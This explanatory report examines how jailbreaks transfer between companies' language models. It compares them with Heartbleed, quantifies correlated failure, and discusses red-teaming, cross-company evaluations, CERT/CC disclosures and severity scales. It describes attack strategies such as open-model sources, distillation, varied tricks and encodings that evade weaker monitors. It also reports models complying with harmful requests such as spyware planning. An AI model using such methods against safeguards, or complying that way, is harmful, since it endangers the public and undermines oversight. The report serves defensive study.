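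*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it compared got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong, though some of these may be mistakes in the answer key. On some of the 160 questions, all the models chose the same wrong answer, while on others their answers were spread almost as widely as random guesses. So models can fail on the same question without making the same mistake. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

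These studies measure wrong answers rather than jailbreaks, and the 60% figure is not a transfer rate because it leaves out every question that only one of the two models got wrong. A transfer rate has to count the prompts that break the source model but fail on the target. Wrong answers and jailbreaks also have different causes. A model gets an exam question wrong because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly, but it can comply with a harmful request because it understood it well, and it may need considerable ability to give a dangerous answer. The studies do show that models from different companies can have similar weaknesses, which makes correlated jailbreaks less surprising.

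### Comparing a prompt with Heartbleed

Heartbleed and a jailbreak that works on several companies' models look similar to an attacker, since one discovery lets them attack many targets. But the two differ in most ways that matter to the people who have to fix the systems.

| | Heartbleed | A transferable prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What the systems have in common | The same faulty code | A similar tendency to comply |
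| Reach | Every server with an affected version and heartbeat switched on | Some models, on some attempts |
| How to find affected systems | Check the version, or send one test message | Test each model |
| Repair | One patch, which everyone installs | Each developer retrains its own model or adds a filter |
| Protection from using another system | Complete, if the other system lacks the flaw | Partial |

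Littlewood and colleagues point out that identical copies of a program all fail together on any input that triggers a design fault. If everybody runs the same copy, $\theta$ is 1 for inputs that trigger the fault and 0 for all others. Then $\theta^2=\theta$, so the probability that two systems fail together equals the probability that one fails. Shared code is thus the extreme case of correlated failure. For most transferable prompts, $\theta$ is between 0 and 1, and published transfer rates range from zero to nearly 100% depending on the target.

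An attacker who sent the Heartbleed message to a vulnerable server could expect it to work, although what leaked varied. An adversarial prompt is less reliable, and may fail on a model once and work on the next attempt. Attackers can make up for much of this by trying several prompts. In the worked example, where each strong prompt has a 50% chance of working on a given model, an attacker who tried ten would succeed with at least one 99.9% of the time ($1-0.5^{10}$), provided that the attempts are independent.

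**Finding the affected systems.** OpenSSL's developers could list the versions that contained the flaw. Nobody can make such a list for a prompt, because users can't tell from a model's version number which requests it will refuse. Somebody has to send the prompt to each model, and a refusal is weaker evidence than the version number of a patched OpenSSL release, since a slightly different wording might have worked. Researchers can use similarity between models to decide which to test first.

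The same OpenSSL patch fixed every copy it was installed on. AI developers can't share repairs this way, because a change to one model's parameters is meaningless in a model with different parameters. They can share adversarial prompts and each train their own models on them. This training makes a model less likely to comply with those prompts, but the model may still comply sometimes, and the training may do little against prompts in a different style.

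Developers who repair their models separately may also fix the shared weaknesses last. Suppose both developers in the worked example train their models to refuse all the weak prompts but make no progress on the strong ones. Each model's failure rate falls from 5.9% to 5.0%, while the rate at which both fail together stays at 2.5%. The chance that a prompt that breaks one model also breaks the other therefore rises from 42.5% to 50%. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in ordinary programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike.

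Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a similar pattern in commercial AI services that label pictures, text and speech. Services from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft failed on the same cases more often than expected. When one service improved, it mostly improved on cases that its competitors already got right.

**Diversity.** Websites that used a TLS library without the flaw were completely safe from Heartbleed. Using several language models gives only partial protection. Littlewood and colleagues report that in Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than the best single programs. Ron and colleagues found that voting in threes reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Much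 of that gain came from outvoting one bad program that caused over half of all the failures.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit of voting is lost when programs don't fail independently, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems, then combined the programs in groups of three or five. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. This was only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs in a group. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to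 tell which one from the vote.

A company could use diversity against jailbreaks by having a second model check the first one's answers. In the worked example, an attack that has to jailbreak both models succeeds on 2.5% of prompts, compared with 5.9% for one model alone. If the models failed independently, the rate would be 0.35%. The example treats checking an answer as equivalent to refusing a request, but the checker reads different text and may detect harm in an answer even if the original prompt would have jailbroken it. On the other hand, Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge tends to accept wrong answers when it would make the same mistake itself.

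Offering users a choice between the two models has the opposite effect. An attacker then needs to break only one of them, and can do so with 9.3% of the prompts.

### Which comparison fits better

Knight and Leveson's programs are the better comparison for models from competing companies. Developers build these models separately, but for similar purposes and partly from the same materials. The models are vulnerable to many, but not all, of the same prompts. No shared file or line of code explains this overlap, so nobody can remove it with one patch.

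The strongest argument for the Heartbleed comparison is that many products share a model. Thousands of applications can send their users' text to the same one, and a prompt that jailbreaks it may work in all of them. The model is a common component, as OpenSSL was for websites. A product's own filters and instructions may stop the prompt, but the model's developer has to make the main repair. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the repair can be quicker than it was for Heartbleed, because customers don't have to install anything. For open-weight models, everyone who has downloaded a copy must replace it, and people may have made modified versions that the developer doesn't know about.

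Models with different names may also have more in common than their developers disclose. A model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and in those cases they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A shared origin would explain this agreement, though the answers alone cannot prove one. If hidden connections are common, outsiders will overestimate how many independent models there are.

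Distillation is another reason to expect something closer to a shared flaw, because a student model can become vulnerable to the same prompts as its teacher. Training methods that many developers share could also work like the unsafe web standards that Birman and Schneider described. If so, developers could remove the weakness from many models by changing the method, although each would still have to retrain its model.

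The Heartbleed comparison therefore fits products that use the same model, and may nearly fit models that descend from one another. It is misleading when a prompt found on one company's model works on another company's, which is the surprising kind of transfer. That would change if researchers traced a group of successful prompts to a particular dataset or teacher model. Developers could then list the models that had used it, much as the OpenSSL team listed the affected versions.

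## What transfer means for testing one model before release

Before a company releases a language model, its staff and sometimes outside testers spend days or weeks looking for jailbreaks in that one model. Meanwhile, users, researchers and criminals are looking for jailbreaks in all the models already released, and they will continue after the new one comes out. If some of the prompts these people find also work on the new model, testing it in isolation will make it look harder to jailbreak than it is.

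This argument rests on three premises. The search outside the company must be larger or more varied than the testers' own. Some of the prompts it finds must work on the new model. The testers must not already have those prompts, because otherwise they could try them before release.

### How the two searches compare

The time that companies allow for testing varies greatly. The Hacker News cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI gave its staff and outside groups less than a week for safety checks before releasing its reasoning model o3. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, describes an Anthropic defence that testers attacked 198,000 times over more than 1,700 hours, finding some narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. The 2025 agent competition drew roughly 82,000 attempts per model, so a company that spends enough can match a large public effort, at least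 in the number of attempts.

The testers have to stop searching at some point, though, while the public can keep trying for as long as the company offers the model. The public also brings more varied ideas and can use attack methods invented after the test. The premise that the public searches more than the testers is therefore plausible for nearly every model over its whole life, even if a careful company has done more searching by the day of release.

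Whether attacks found on other models will work on the new model depends mainly on how well its developer has protected it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from many developers, found a universal jailbreak (one that works on many requests) in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. But the effort needed varied widely. On one leading system, an expert needed only 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked. On another, released six months later, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack.

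More recent results show an even wider gap. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on four companies' models in July 2026 and reported the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its program combined known jailbreak techniques in many ways and sent several hundred thousand prompts. Hundreds of the resulting attacks worked reliably on the two weakest models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none did on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In the competition, too, attacks that had broken a weak model never worked on the strongest one. Any particular prompt from elsewhere is therefore unlikely to work on a well-protected model.

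The testers can also collect many of the attacks that outsiders find. FAR.AI says the components of some successful attacks came from public forums and code repositories, where anyone could find them in about 15 minutes. This weakens the third premise for published attacks, but not for attacks that people keep secret, that another company has received in confidence, or that nobody has invented yet.

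### Why variety matters more than the number of prompts

Even a small chance per prompt can add up. Suppose that people have collected 500 prompts that work on other models, and that each has a 1% chance of working on the new one. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one prompt works is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{500}\approx 99.3\%$$

Now suppose that all 500 prompts are variants of one trick, so either all of them work on the new model or none do. The probability that at least one works falls to 1%. The average number of working prompts is five in both cases, but with a single trick it comes from a 1% chance that all 500 work.

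The table shows some cases in between. Each trick has a 1% chance of working, and its variants succeed or fail together.

| Different tricks | Variants of each | Chance that at least one prompt works |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 5 | 63.4% |
| 50 | 10 | 39.5% |
| 10 | 50 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 500 | 1.0% |

Real collections lie somewhere between the first and last rows. Some of the successful attacks in the agent competition were nearly identical, so counting prompts would overstate how many ideas the participants had, but variants of the same trick don't always succeed or fail together. Still, adding an eleventh trick to the collection in the fourth row raises the chance of success from 9.6% to 10.5%, while adding another thousand variants of the first ten doesn't change it.

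The same reasoning limits what a tester can conclude when no prompt works. Let $p$ be the share of all such prompts that would work on the model. If the tester tries 500 independent prompts and they all fail, the highest value of $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that solves

$$(1-p)^{500}=0.05$$

which is about 0.6%. For any higher value, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. But at 0.6%, another 500 independent prompts would include at least one success 95% of the time. And if the tester's 500 prompts contained only ten different tricks, the clean result would be compatible with success rates of up to 26% per trick.

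Designers of shared tests seem aware of the problem. MLCommons (2026), the industry group behind the AILuminate requests, is developing a jailbreak benchmark and lists balanced coverage of every attack type among its priorities. It also plans to revise its classification of attacks as new strategies emerge. A fixed list would become less informative each year, partly because developers can train their models on it.

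### Starting a test with other models' attacks

Transfer also helps testers, who can begin with attacks that worked on other models. If one succeeds on the new model, they have found a real weakness with almost no effort, and the developer can fix it before release. The expert who broke a leading system in 10 minutes with a known attack found a weakness that its developer could have found just as easily.

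Earlier results can also show which models most need attention. Helm and colleagues tried to identify the most vulnerable quarter of a group of models using each model's answers to 50 prompts, about 2% of the full set, along with the answers of models tested earlier. Their method scored 0.94, where random guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect method would score 1. A company with hundreds of versions of a model could use this method to decide which ones to test fully. But the method predicts an average attack success rate, and one strong prompt can still succeed against a model with a low average.

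A tester can run a large search for adversarial prompts on an open-weight model, without paying for access or triggering another company's monitoring, and then try the best prompts on a closed model. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, prompts that had worked on several small open models were far more likely than others to work on other models. Starting with an open model helps outside testers most, since a developer's own staff can already search its model with full access to the parameters.

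Defenders can also use transfer after release. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) bases a safeguard on the observation that a prompt built to break a large model often gets an unsafe answer from a small one too. A very small model drafts several answers to each prompt before the main model sees it. An existing filter then examines the prompt together with the drafts, which can reveal a harmful purpose that the prompt disguises.

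The tests of this design used three large models and six small ones, the small ones having at most about a billion parameters each. On average, the design reduced the rate of missed attacks by 32.4% compared with a filter that read only the prompt, and by 17.38% compared with one that also read the large model's answer. These reductions varied widely, with standard deviations of about 33% and 45% respectively, so the design probably did worse than an ordinary filter in some cases. It approved 98% of harmless prompts, the same share as the other filters.

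An attacker who knows about such a defence could look for prompts that the small model can't interpret. The UK AI Security Institute describes a similar weakness in monitoring systems, which may fail if the main model can interpret a language or encoding that the weaker monitoring model can't. Relying on transfer from large models to small ones helps catch existing attacks, but it gives attackers a reason to make new ones that don't transfer that way.

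### What a model proves by resisting them

A model's success against a set of known attacks is much weaker evidence of robustness than its failure would be of vulnerability. One of OpenAI's tests illustrates this. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI (2025) took conversations its testers had designed to make particular OpenAI models break their operator's instructions, and sent the user's side of each, word for word, to Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both followed the operator's instructions better than o3 did.

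OpenAI had expected Claude to do well, because its testers had aimed the conversations at OpenAI's own models. Replaying conversations on a second model therefore puts the model they were written for at a disadvantage. OpenAI also warns that other models may have weaknesses that this test misses. To find out which model is more robust, testers would have to search equally hard for attacks on each.

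FAR.AI tried to treat the four models it tested equally by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak using FAR.AI's program. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every field tested, and $24 was enough for cybersecurity alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost above $14,000.

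These amounts describe an attacker who uses this program without much skill. FAR.AI says that its result does not certify that a model is safe, and that for some models an expert could find ten times as many universal jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) supports this warning. It reported, five days after the results came out, that somebody had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that produced help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so the two statements come from people who know each other's evidence. The leaderboard result and the reported jailbreak are compatible, because the leaderboard covers a fixed family of attacks and the jailbreak could lie outside it.

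Claude Fable 5 shows a similar contrast. According to CNAS, Anthropic's model card reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. FAR.AI tested the model weeks after its release, so Anthropic may have fixed the weakness by then. Even so, a developer that relied on a set of known attacks before release might have missed this jailbreak.

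### How a tested model can become easier to attack

A test result describes a model on a certain date. An unchanged model may later become easier to jailbreak because attackers' tools have improved. CNAS gives a recent sequence of events. In January 2026, Anthropic reported the defence that had withstood 1,700 hours of attack. In February, the UK AI Security Institute published a stronger automated method for attacking closed models. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These events involve different companies' systems, so they don't measure how much the new method helped, but they show how quickly the balance between attackers and defenders can shift.

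Releasing an open-weight model can have a similar effect, because it gives attackers a new source model whose parameters they can use to search for adversarial prompts. If the open model responds to prompts much as an older closed model does, attacks built on the open model may also work on the closed one.

Distillation could make attacks transfer even better, as it did in the experiment by Angell and colleagues. Months after a closed system's release, somebody could train a model on its answers and use that model as a better source of attacks, without changing the system itself. A developer that learns of such a model could use it to search for attacks and repeat its own tests.

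Releasing an open model can also make a jailbreak of a closed model less harmful, because an attacker gains little from the jailbreak if the open model can do the same dangerous task. Anthropic makes this point in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, using the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before then would have been severe. Today it would rate zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. An open release could make a jailbreak of an older closed model more likely but less valuable. The danger grows mainly when the open model is similar enough to the closed one to help attackers find jailbreaks but cannot do the same harm itself.

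### Tests by competitors and governments

The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic was an early attempt to look for problems that one company might not think to test for. Each ran its internal tests on the other's models, with some of the filters around them relaxed, and saw the other's results before publication. The exercise shows what cross-testing can find, but it did not help either company before a launch because the models were already public.

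OpenAI's jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each reworded in about 20 ways, and scored models on the tenth of attempts that produced the most harmful answers. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini and both Claude models resisted most attempts, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. The rewording that worked best on Anthropic's Claude models also worked on OpenAI's two GPT models, and did so more consistently. OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted it and was less vulnerable to it than the Claude models were.

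Claude's scores initially made it look a little less robust than o3. After reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI concluded that most of the difference came from errors by the automatic judge, which had often marked a tactful refusal as a failure. This conclusion is more credible because it favours OpenAI's competitor.

Anthropic used a quite different method in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). A version of Claude played the user in more than a thousand long, simulated conversations. When the operator's instructions encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks or developing spyware. A direct request was usually enough, without a jailbreak. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more, and Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

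These findings did not depend on transfer. Anthropic made them because its testers searched differently, using unusual instructions and long conversations. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can explore every useful idea for a test, which parallels the worked example's point about variety in prompts. Asking another team to search the new model may therefore add more than replaying a long list of that team's old attacks.

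Government testers also have the advantage of seeing many companies' systems. The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 since November 2023. It found that simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to break. A model's ability explained little of this difference, since in data from the agent competition, its score on a difficult science test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters most.

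Protection also varied within a single model. Requests about biological weapons were often much harder to get past the safeguards than other harmful requests, because companies had built special monitoring for them. A test in a well-defended field may therefore provide little evidence about how well the rest of the model is protected. A prompt transferred from another model may fail on biological requests but still work for fraud or malware.

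FAR.AI concludes from the differences between companies that how well the public is protected depends heavily on the least protected capable model people can reach, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try the next. Testing one model thoroughly can't change that. The UK AI Security Institute is somewhat more optimistic about protecting only the best models. If only those models have a dangerous ability, strong safeguards on them can delay its misuse until cheaper models catch up, which gives others time to prepare.

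### When one prompt affects several companies

If a tester finds a prompt that works on several companies' models, each company needs to learn of it to fix its own model. The clearest public example is CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025). It describes two jailbreaks written in ordinary language, one that relies on a fictional scenario and one that relies on questions about how the model should refuse. The first worked with almost the same wording on services from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The second worked on the same services except Meta's.

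CERT/CC rates the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own" but says that their systemic nature increases the risk. It sees a sign of a common weakness in the fact that the same wording works almost everywhere. It doesn't identify the cause, which could be similar gaps in safety training or a deeper flaw. The notice names services but doesn't say which model versions the reporters tested or how often the prompts worked. A developer would have to run its own test to find out whether its next model had the weakness.

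The process also differed from an ordinary software repair. CERT/CC told most of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, for its Grok chatbot, on 8 April. It published the notice on 25 April, so most had 50 days to respond and X had 17. According to the notice, several companies sent statements and changed their services, but it prints only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek called the attack a traditional jailbreak and denied that it was a flaw in the system's architecture. The notice lists DeepSeek as unaffected by the first jailbreak, although the notice's description includes DeepSeek among the affected services.

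A jailbreak that affects one company is easier to handle. In December 2024, CERT/CC told OpenAI about an attack that confused ChatGPT about the historical period under discussion. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) followed 45 days later and reported that OpenAI had dealt with the problem. CERT/CC had only one company to inform, only one service had to change, and the notice could quote OpenAI's response.

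Both cases reached the companies because the finders went to CERT/CC. Many other finders have nowhere to report jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported them. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite route for such reports, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting flaws. When Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025, the only reply was automatic. Google says such problems require long-term work across several disciplines and don't suit a disclosure program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after learning from a few examples.

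Both companies' reward programs for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant who has reported a jailbreak to one company may also warn another whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly allows such warnings. Without that permission, the first company to receive a report could repair its own model while other companies' models remained vulnerable, and testers elsewhere would not know what to look for.

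### Proposals for sharing reports

Several groups want one report to reach everyone concerned. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduces FLARE-AI, an open-source system that sends a user's single completed form to the relevant companies and other organizations. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), examined 12 existing reporting systems and found that people often don't know where to report a flaw, and that recipients rarely pass reports on.

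One of the destinations for these reports is CERT/CC's coordination system. CERT/CC's experts can then examine a flaw across different products, give it a public identification number and inform all the affected suppliers, according to Carnegie Mellon University, which runs CERT/CC. This would make the procedure used for VU#667211 routine. But when Zhu and colleagues announced the reporting system in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to a few organizations.

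Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would rate each jailbreak, inform all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the companies a limited time to fix it before the finder could publish. The companies would fund a reward for the finder, and the public would see statistics on how quickly each company had responded. CNAS wants two US government agencies, one of them the National Security Agency, to do a similar job by reproducing each reported jailbreak and testing it and its variants on models from across the industry.

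The clearinghouse or agency could test a reported prompt on many models, which the person who found it usually can't do. An independent researcher may have tried the prompt on two or three services and has no access to models that companies are still preparing for release. If the clearinghouse or agency had access to those models too, a prompt found on one company's product could be used in another company's pre-release test.

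The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged an agreement that lets members such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share this kind of information with each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. Outsiders currently have no good way to tell whether a company has tested a new model against what its competitors know.

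### Leaks, competition and severity

Sharing a working prompt also makes a leak more likely, because every recipient could pass it on. The same concern complicated the disclosure of Heartbleed. A leaked jailbreak takes even less skill to use, since anyone can paste it into a chat window. For this reason, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential and let researchers publish only a general description after a repair or a fixed period. A description of the trick and a few examples would often be enough for developers, and would also best help a tester widen a search.

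Open-weight models make it harder to decide when to disclose an adversarial prompt. A confidential period makes sense if all the affected companies can repair their products before it ends. But a developer can't repair the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so a prompt that works on those copies will still work afterward, however long the period lasts. Those who coordinate the disclosure have to decide whether a public description would do more to help other developers protect their models than to help people attack the open one.

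Competition law may limit what companies are willing to share, because authorities can object when rivals exchange commercially sensitive information. A jailbreak prompt reveals little about prices or business plans, but a conversation about how to respond to it could reveal more, such as when a company intends to launch a model or how its filters work. An independent clearinghouse would reduce this concern by passing on only the prompt.

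Companies may also have their own reasons to ignore a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that one is fear of lawsuits, since a written record that a company knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. The same fear would give a developer a reason not to test its own model with jailbreaks that worked on other companies' models, or at least not to record the results.

The lack of a common scale for severity became a practical problem in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon and other companies reported jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. According to CNAS, the US government considered the source highly credible and barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then withdrew it from the public entirely. Anthropic described the problem as a potential narrow jailbreak for which it had only verbal evidence. It later restored access and told Quartz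 (2026) and others that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks.

Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. It runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on how much more the jailbreak gives an attacker than existing tools do, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily somebody can turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers can find it. CNAS proposes a similar list of factors and adds whether the jailbreak works in long conversations and tasks.

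Neither scale counts how many companies' models a jailbreak affects. The two jailbreaks in VU#667211 could therefore get a low score at each company, although together they exposed services from eight. Anthropic's draft might even lower the score of a transferable jailbreak, because it measures the attacker's gain over what other widely available tools and models can do. If the same prompt already gets the same help from four competitors' models, jailbreaking a fifth adds little. Each company could then reasonably treat the problem as minor while nobody fixed it. The draft does allow reviewers to raise a score when a jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with other known flaws, and they could do the same for one that works across the industry.
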